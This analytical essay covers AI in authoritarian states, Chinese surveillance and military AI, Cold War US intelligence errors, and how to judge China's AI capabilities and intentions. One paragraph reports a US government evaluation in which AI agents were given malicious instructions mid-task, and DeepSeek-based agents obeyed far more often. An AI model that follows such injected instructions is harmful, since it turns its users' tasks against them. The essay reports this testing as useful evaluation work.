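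They say that better technology can't remove the problem, because opponents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the data. This overstates the difficulty caused by rarity. If the police run a second check on the 10,089 people, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, they are left with 81 real threats and about 100 innocent people. A police state can also check a lot of people. Applied once to 1.4 billion people, the middle threshold would flag about 14 million, and 3,500 officers could review them all in a year at half an hour each.

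People who adapt and officials who cheat are harder to deal with. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings and planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling. The codes were supposed to give the state reliable information about infection, but officials used them to prevent an embarrassing protest.

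Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that governments tighten control until people resist, then loosen it abruptly, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. After the "blank paper" protests of November 2022, the government dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December. But the policy had also become very expensive, and the Omicron variant spread too easily for lockdowns to contain. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about AI, since a government that enforced the same rules with paper records would probably have faced the same choice.

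### Feeding a regime's assumptions back to it

Farrell and colleagues argue more broadly that AI can return a government's own beliefs to it as if they were new evidence. The government decides what the system should look for, which data it learns from and how to interpret the results. The system's output then influences the next round of data.

Two districts may have equally many dissidents but different numbers of police. If 60 officers go to the first and 40 to the second, and each officer makes one arrest, a program trained on those arrests will estimate that the first district has 50% more dissidents and recommend sending 60 officers there again. Those officers make 60 arrests, so the forecast appears correct. More arrest data collected this way would never reveal that the districts have equally many dissidents, because the arrests depend on where the police look.

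Democracies can have a similar problem. Pluralistic describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave a predictive policing program the 2010 drug arrest records from Oakland, California. The program directed police mainly to a Black, working-class neighbourhood, although a survey showed drug use across the city. Lum and Isaac could expose the error because they had independent survey data and were free to publish a comparison that made the police look bad. Farrell and colleagues think that citizens of an autocracy have fewer ways to correct such errors, and that its leaders may not notice them because the leaders share the assumptions built into the program.

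Training on censored text can also build assumptions into an AI system. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Both versions represented words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom, equality and events in Chinese history. An official who used the Baidu version to sort citizens' comments might get a different picture of public opinion than the Wikipedia version would give, without knowing why.

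China's campaign against rural poverty shows how officials can corrupt the data even when the leader wants the truth. Xi presented the campaign as a success for AI and big data. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and he questioned the use of uniform numerical targets. Farrell and colleagues use this case to support their argument, but Xi did eventually learn what was wrong, which counts against the strongest form of that argument.

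Farrell later described the article's claims as plausible arguments, and no study has compared the policy errors of governments that rely heavily on AI with those of governments that don't. The KGB's RYAN model in the 1980s is an earlier example of a computer model built on its users' premise, but its analysts already expected an American attack before they had the computer.

### How surveillance has helped Chinese AI companies

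A state can gain a lot from surveillance even if it learns little about what its citizens think. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that repression and innovation in facial recognition reinforced each other in China. The study combined news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts, according to MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*.

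One study found that local police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. To test whether it worked, the researchers looked at weather that makes protests more likely, and found that such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. Their records of unrest also came from news reports, so part of the apparent effect may be less reporting of protests rather than fewer protests.

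The evidence on innovation is stronger. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (an increase of 48.6%), many of them for commercial customers. Companies with these contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting, and the researchers found no sign that other AI companies suffered.

Access to government data probably explains part of this. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that companies developed considerably more commercial software after contracts with police agencies that could collect a lot of surveillance video than after contracts with agencies that could collect little. Facial recognition also avoids the problem Eddie Yang described, because a camera can record people's faces whether or not they say what they think.

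This evidence counts against the idea that political control always holds back technology. Still, Beraja and colleagues note that most of the new products were small advances, and that neither China's stability nor its AI industry depends mainly on surveillance. Their finding also doesn't show that leaders received better information. The central government learns about local problems partly through protests, so technology that prevents protests may leave it less well informed.

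Weber gives an example of how surveillance can fail to predict behaviour even when everyone is visible. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away, for fun. The authorities had weeks to watch the trips on camera but were still shocked by the size of the crowds. They could see how many students were on the road, but to forecast the next night's crowd they needed some idea of why the students were going.

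### AI in Chinese military command

Chinese military writers hope that AI can make up for weak commanders. China last fought a major war in 1979, so few of its officers have been in combat. Since about 2015 the military press has complained of the "five incapables": some officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, collected such complaints in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019).

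AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016 encouraged hopes that computers could help. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's study for an American think tank, reports that some Chinese strategists expected AI to speed up war until people could no longer keep up with the decisions. In September 2017 a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences beat human teams 7–1 in a national wargaming contest. But a wargame has fixed rules, and a program can practise it as often as its designers like. Commanders in a real war have to work with false reports and an enemy who changes his methods.

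In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an AI commander to replace senior officers in simulated wars, because the officers rarely had time to take part. The researchers designed it to think like an experienced commander, including his flaws, and limited its memory to imitate human forgetting. This makes it a useful stand-in for exercises, but it will also reproduce the mistakes of the commanders it imitates. The program is used only in simulations because the party insists that humans command the armed forces.

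Chinese specialists have published serious doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by CSET researcher Sam Bresnick, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. In them, specialists said that the armed forces had trouble collecting and managing military data, and that their sensors and communication networks weren't good enough. They also worried that commanders couldn't understand or trust the output of AI systems, and that the systems might escalate a crisis.

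This criticism is candid and appeared in journals that foreigners could read. But most of it supports a request for better equipment, as Marshal Ogarkov's warnings about American weapons did. Writing that the army needs more data is safer than writing that its AI systems are wrong because officers falsify their training results.

Officers who fear their leader can also influence the AI forecasts he receives. The Soviet General Staff softened its models of nuclear war, and a Chinese military staff could do the same to an AI forecast of a war over Taiwan. For example, it could enter the readiness that each unit reports instead of what inspectors find. The forecast might then be more dangerous than an officer's opinion, because it would look objective and the leader couldn't see which numbers someone had inflated.

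Recent purges have given Chinese officers more reason to be careful. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. Both had fought in the border conflict with Vietnam, so Xi lost two of his few senior advisers with combat experience. The military's newspaper accused them of undermining Xi's authority over the armed forces, a charge that could make any disagreement with him look dangerous.

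The purges may also remove people who were supplying false information. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that, according to American intelligence, corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that is true, officers had been reporting that missiles that could not fly were ready, and any AI system that used their reports would have counted those missiles as ready too.

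## How outside governments judge a closed rival's technology

Foreign governments that study a closed state often have to rely on what its officials write and say. If Chinese officers report that broken missiles are ready, American analysts who intercept the reports may believe them too. The United States has made large errors in both directions. In 1962 senior officials feared a Soviet lead in computing that didn't exist. In 1984 intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war, although some probably did.

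### The cybernetics scare

On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led a CIA task force on Soviet cybernetics, gave an informal talk to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's house. According to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), he held their attention until news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. Officials asked him for more information even during the crisis.

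On 20 October Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian on President Kennedy's staff, wrote to Robert Kennedy that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He thought self-teaching computers might be running whole groups of Soviet industries by 1970. He concluded that "we are finished" if the United States kept neglecting cybernetics.

The alarm rested largely on what Soviet enthusiasts had announced. The party programme of 1961 promised that industry, transport and planning would use computers widely, and the Academy of Sciences published its book on cybernetics and communism in time for the congress that adopted the programme. Ford's task force treated these hopes as government policy. Later analysts also relied on signs of activity. A 1965 CIA report on Soviet cybernetics cited weekly meetings to coordinate research and at least six major conferences,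 and concluded that Soviet progress was accelerating.

Baltic Worlds compares several of the CIA's reports with what existed at the time.

| Year of report | What the CIA reported | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects were planning the Moscow centre of a national economic information system, on a site already chosen | The institute in charge had a few rooms and no computer, and moved into its own building in the mid-1970s |
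| 1965 | Regional links would connect computer centres by 1967 | Centres rarely had more than one machine, and no network linked them |
| 1966 | 350 computer centres might become nodes of a national network | All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968 |

The institute got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. The network that worried the CIA was an early version of OGAS, which the Politburo reduced to a small part of the original plan in 1970.

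Soviet scientists had good reason to promise a great deal, because they needed the party's support for a subject it had recently condemned. American officials who took these promises literally adopted an optimism produced by Soviet politics. More Soviet speeches and conference programmes couldn't correct the error, since the same enthusiasts had written most of them. Counting working computers would have been far more useful.

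President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a second opinion in November 1962. Wiesner assembled a panel of scientists and economists, which reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the research American companies already did on their own operations, and that nobody had worked out how to use the enormous amount of data the Soviet Union was collecting. The panel dismissed the threat although, as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who took part in its work, later recalled, confirming it would have brought his own field all the money it could use. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

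An open government had produced competing forecasts, and the sceptics were right, but they didn't end the alarm. The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, while the CIA sent another secret report to about a hundred officials in February 1964. Three years later an American air force colonel was still warning that Moscow might impose a computerised system of control on the United States.

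### Why analysts dismissed Soviet fear in 1984

Two decades later the CIA and the other intelligence agencies had to explain some strange Soviet behaviour, including the KGB's RYAN watch for a nuclear attack. They stated in joint estimates in May and August 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board examined both estimates in 1990 and was dismayed by how the analysts had reached their conclusion.

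The analysts explained each unusual event separately, for example as a routine exercise or a response to new American missiles, and paid too little attention to the pattern. They knew that some Soviet air units had gone on alert during the Able Archer exercise in November 1983. Because only selected units had done so, they concluded that Moscow had not expected an attack. But the board found that they had apparently assumed that any unit they had no information about was at normal readiness.

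Analysts can underestimate a rival's readiness if they assume that the units they can't observe are not on alert. Suppose they can observe 10 of 40 air units and find 4 of them on alert. A reasonable first guess for the whole force is 16, but an analyst who assumes the other 30 are not on alert will report only 4.

The analysts also knew about Moscow's orders to the KGB stations, but thought the orders only reflected propaganda circulating in the Soviet bureaucracy. Far into the May text, they conceded that the fear might be real and that they lacked adequate information on the leaders' state of mind, but their main conclusions were much more confident.

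Many American officials found the fear hard to believe because they knew their own government wasn't planning an attack. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, told the board that he had struggled to accept that the Soviets could fear something so preposterous. Intelligence analysts call the error of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do "mirror-imaging". McFarlane also wondered why Soviet diplomats hadn't raised the matter if the fear was real. But a few months earlier, Soviet leaders had refused to see a personal emissary the president had sent to Moscow.

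Some officials disagreed. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent President Reagan a memorandum based on work by a small warning staff. It listed measures such as converting tractor factories to make tanks, delaying troop rotations and keeping the army out of the harvest. Casey argued that these were too expensive to be bluster. Reagan was surprised, but officials who had just agreed on the May estimate were annoyed, and they repeated its conclusion in August. The senior warning officer objected to the August draft. The rules didn't allow him to add his comments to the estimate, so he sent its drafter a memorandum.

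The British Foreign Office was also worried, and the ambassador took its concerns to the State Department. The official who had briefed the ambassador's host before the meeting told the board that he wrote his sceptical account to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the British only wanted Reagan to soften his language.

In 1983 the main assessment agency of Australia, another close ally, told its government that the balance of power had moved decisively towards the Soviet Union, according to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015). The article says the agency's analysts were repeating the American view. Soviet leaders thought the balance had moved the other way. Washington could have mistaken Australia's agreement for independent confirmation.

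This happened even though the analysts had no dictator to fear. The warning officers were free to disagree, but they had less standing than the specialists on the Soviet Union, and joining the warning staff didn't always help a career. In a 1988 estimate, the intelligence agencies accepted that the Soviet fear had been real, but they put the discussion in an annex that very few people could read. That December, a more widely circulated estimate repeated the old doubts.

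The board may have overstated how frightened Soviet leaders were. Historians still disagree about this, and the board admitted that some of its confidence came from information the analysts of 1984 didn't have. But its criticism of their method holds either way, because the analysts knew too little about how the Kremlin made decisions to be so certain about what its leaders believed.

### What the board proposed

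In the board's view, the analysts' most serious mistake was to forecast a single outcome. This encourages analysts to assume that tomorrow will be like today, and hides the danger of being wrong. For the most important questions, the board wanted them to do three things:

1. Describe every major interpretation of the evidence in full.
2. Give each one a rough probability, such as "slightly better than even".
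3. Judge the risk to the United States if it rejected that interpretation and it turned out to be true.

In 1984 the Soviet warnings might have been propaganda, part of a power struggle in which some leaders gained by exaggerating the American threat, or sincere. Analysts could reasonably have considered sincere fear the least likely explanation, though the board thought that would have been a mistake. But wrongly dismissing it was the most dangerous error, because American commanders might then hold exercises that looked to Moscow like the start of an attack.

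The board explicitly opposed competing teams and more dissenting opinions because it thought an estimate shouldn't come from a debate within government in which rivals showed off their advocacy. This approach leaves the estimate to one team, which can overlook an interpretation that none of its members finds plausible. The 1984 estimates did contain alternatives, but the analysts explained them away. Competing teams, however, may each exaggerate their case, as the CIA's cybernetics specialists and Soviet ministries both did.

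The board gave no formula for combining probability and risk. The simplest method is to multiply them. The example below applies this method to what China's leaders expect from AI, using invented numbers and rating risk from 0 to 10.

| What China's leaders may expect | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will mainly raise productivity, like earlier industrial technology | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
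| AI may escape human control, including the party's | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| The first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, and it may be the United States | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |

If Washington wrongly rejects the first interpretation, it may waste money on a race that Beijing isn't running. If it wrongly rejects the second, it may miss a chance to agree on safety measures. The third is the least likely, but it needs the most attention because wrongly rejecting it is the most dangerous. American officials might support a huge training run as an ordinary commercial project, while China's leaders saw stopping it as their last chance to prevent permanent defeat. Beijing might respond with sabotage or force.

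That ranking depends on the estimates. If the probability of the third interpretation fell to 10% and that of the first rose to 60%, the scores would be 1.2, 1.5 and 1.0, and the second interpretation would score highest. Analysts who can't tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance shouldn't take the order too seriously, but they will at least have described all three possibilities to decision-makers.

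Multiplying probability by severity also lets anyone push a fear up the list by describing a terrible enough outcome. In the scare of 1962, an official who gave Schlesinger's prediction only a 5% chance, but rated its severity at 40 because it meant losing the Cold War, would also have scored it at 2.0.

A high score is therefore a reason to look for better evidence and take cheap precautions, but not necessarily to spend heavily. Counting Soviet computers would have cost little and reduced the 5%. In the Chinese example, a direct line between the two governments might cut the danger of the third interpretation by a quarter, lowering its score from 2.0 to 1.5. The line would be worth having if its drawbacks scored below 0.5 on the same scale.

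### Measuring what China can build

Americans made both errors by using evidence about one question to answer another. Officials in 1962 treated Soviet ambitions as evidence of what Soviet computers could do. Analysts in the 1980s concluded that Soviet leaders felt secure, partly because Soviet forces looked strong enough to strike back after a surprise attack. Observers of China's AI also have to distinguish between what China can build, what its leaders believe about the technology, and what they fear.

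China's technical ability is the easiest of these to measure. Anyone can download many of China's best AI models and give them the same tasks as American ones, whereas nobody in Washington could test a Soviet planning network.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluated three DeepSeek models and published the results in September 2025. Its staff ran the downloaded models on their own servers and compared them with four American models. The best American model did better on almost every test, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. The staff also gave AI agents malicious instructions in the middle of a task. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those built on the leading American models. The Commerce Department enforces the chip controls against China, so it isn't a neutral judge,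 but other researchers can download the same models and check its results.

The overall gap was small by the end of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published that December, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. China may therefore be close in general ability but further behind in cybersecurity, which matters a great deal for national security.

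A gap of a few months can still matter when models improve quickly. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, a model three months behind could handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's, and one six and a half months behind could handle tasks about a third as long.

These tests cover only models that companies have released, which may not be their best. If American companies kept their models private for four months before release and Chinese companies for only one, a three-month gap between public releases would mean a real gap of six months. If Chinese companies waited longer than American ones, the real gap would be smaller than the public one. Military and intelligence systems may never be made public.

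Test scores also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run. A model is more useful to a country with enough chips for a million copies than to one with enough for a hundred thousand. The scores don't show whether a developer that trained its model on the answers of American models could have reached the same level alone. Some companies may also tune their models to do well on familiar tests.

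American analysts can make these measurements only because Chinese companies choose to publish their models. If Beijing told the companies to stop, analysts would lose their best evidence just when China might have something to hide. They would then be tempted to assume that nothing had changed, as their predecessors did with the air units they couldn't observe.

### Finding out what the leaders believe and fear

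A model's test scores reveal very little about what Xi Jinping expects from AI. Chinese officials may write public statements on AI risk for foreign readers or to please their superiors. Secret instructions are better evidence when they match public warnings. In July 1985, American analysts who examined the Soviet orders to watch for war strongly doubted that Moscow had meant such documents to reach the West, which made propaganda a much weaker explanation for them. An internal order telling Chinese ministries to prepare for superintelligence would be more informative than an article in a party journal.

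How a government uses scarce chips is also good evidence of what it believes, since a government that expected superintelligence soon would have reason to reserve them for one very large training project. But this evidence can mislead, because officials might want such a project but lack the chips or the authority to take them from private companies.

Precautions that require sacrifice are the best sign of fear, and the kind of precaution suggests what a government fears. If China moved data centres away from its coast, its leaders might fear a military attack. If they replaced foreign software with worse Chinese software, they might fear spying or a sudden loss of access. If they delayed a successful model over safety concerns, that would suggest they feared the technology itself.

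Some precautions are reactions to what the other side has just done. Many officials told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that they couldn't match secret American military activity with Soviet responses to it. Analysts who study China could avoid the same problem by keeping one timeline of Chinese precautions and American actions, including chip restrictions, cyber operations and major model releases. Otherwise they may mistake a defensive response for an unprovoked threat.

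The two governments can also ask each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China stressed in its account that AI must always remain under human control.

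The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The known results by early December were therefore broad promises, which the two sides described differently.

The incident channel could become more useful than the promises, because a specific accident gives both sides something to check, but only if officials are willing to report embarrassing failures. If local officials hid an AI accident, as they hid early Covid-19 cases in Wuhan, Beijing might not learn of it in time to tell anyone. American companies might also hesitate to report failures that would help a competitor or invite a lawsuit. If no reports arrive, neither government should conclude that the other has nothing to report. McFarlane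 drew a similar conclusion from Soviet diplomats' silence.

### American cuts to long-range forecasting

The American government needs people with the time to develop several interpretations of China before it can compare them. In 2025 it dismantled two of the offices that did this work.

Staff at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment recognised the importance of Marshal Ogarkov's writings during the Cold War. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to reassign all the office's employees and cancel related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025). A Pentagon spokesman said the department would rebuild the office in line with its own strategic priorities, according to The Independent. He didn't explain how the new mission would differ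 from the old one, according to a New York Times article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025).

Critics of the office before Hegseth arrived included Republican Senator Chuck Grassley, who complained that it wasted money. Democratic Senator Jack Reed objected to its closure. The think tank CNAS (2025) argued that the office's analysts had foreseen China's military challenge decades in advance, with only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. Much of that money paid for outside research, so think tanks had an interest in keeping the office open. They may still be right about its work, but one good forecast doesn't show how often the office was wrong.

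The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office at a lower rank, but the following June a Department of Defense (2026) list of senior officials still recorded the office and its director's post as disestablished and named no new director. A smaller office may do equally good work, but a director who no longer reports to the secretary will find it harder to bring him an unwelcome assessment.

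The other was the Strategic Futures Group, the long-range forecasting arm of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the government's joint intelligence estimates. Every four years the group published a report called *Global Trends*. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the group as part of a wider reorganisation. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that her office had nearly 2,000 staff in February and would have about 1,300 after the planned cuts.

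In a fact sheet, her office, ODNI, gave two main reasons for closing the group. Her team had found that a draft of the 2025 report violated professional standards of analysis, and ODNI objected that the draft served political ends and conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities. Former officials were more specific, telling The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

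The complaint about standards may be justified, but outsiders can't judge it because the government didn't publish the draft. The other complaint is more worrying, because a forecast can contradict everything a president wants and still be correct. If officials closed the group for that reason, they put a political limit on forecasting, even though no analyst went to prison and former officials could describe the dispute to a newspaper.

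Gabbard also told IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, to focus on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never be relevant. That can be reasonable when money is short, but the warning signs before 1984 built up over several years, and the board criticised analysts for trying to explain a few recent events instead of studying the longer trend.

RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, warns that closing the Pentagon office will weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and increase the risk of miscalculation. It's too early to tell whether American forecasts have become worse, and the National Intelligence Council still exists. Private researchers such as Raschka and Epoch AI can replace some of the lost work, because they can test Chinese models without a security clearance. They can do much less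 to find out what China's leaders believe or fear, since the best evidence is usually secret.
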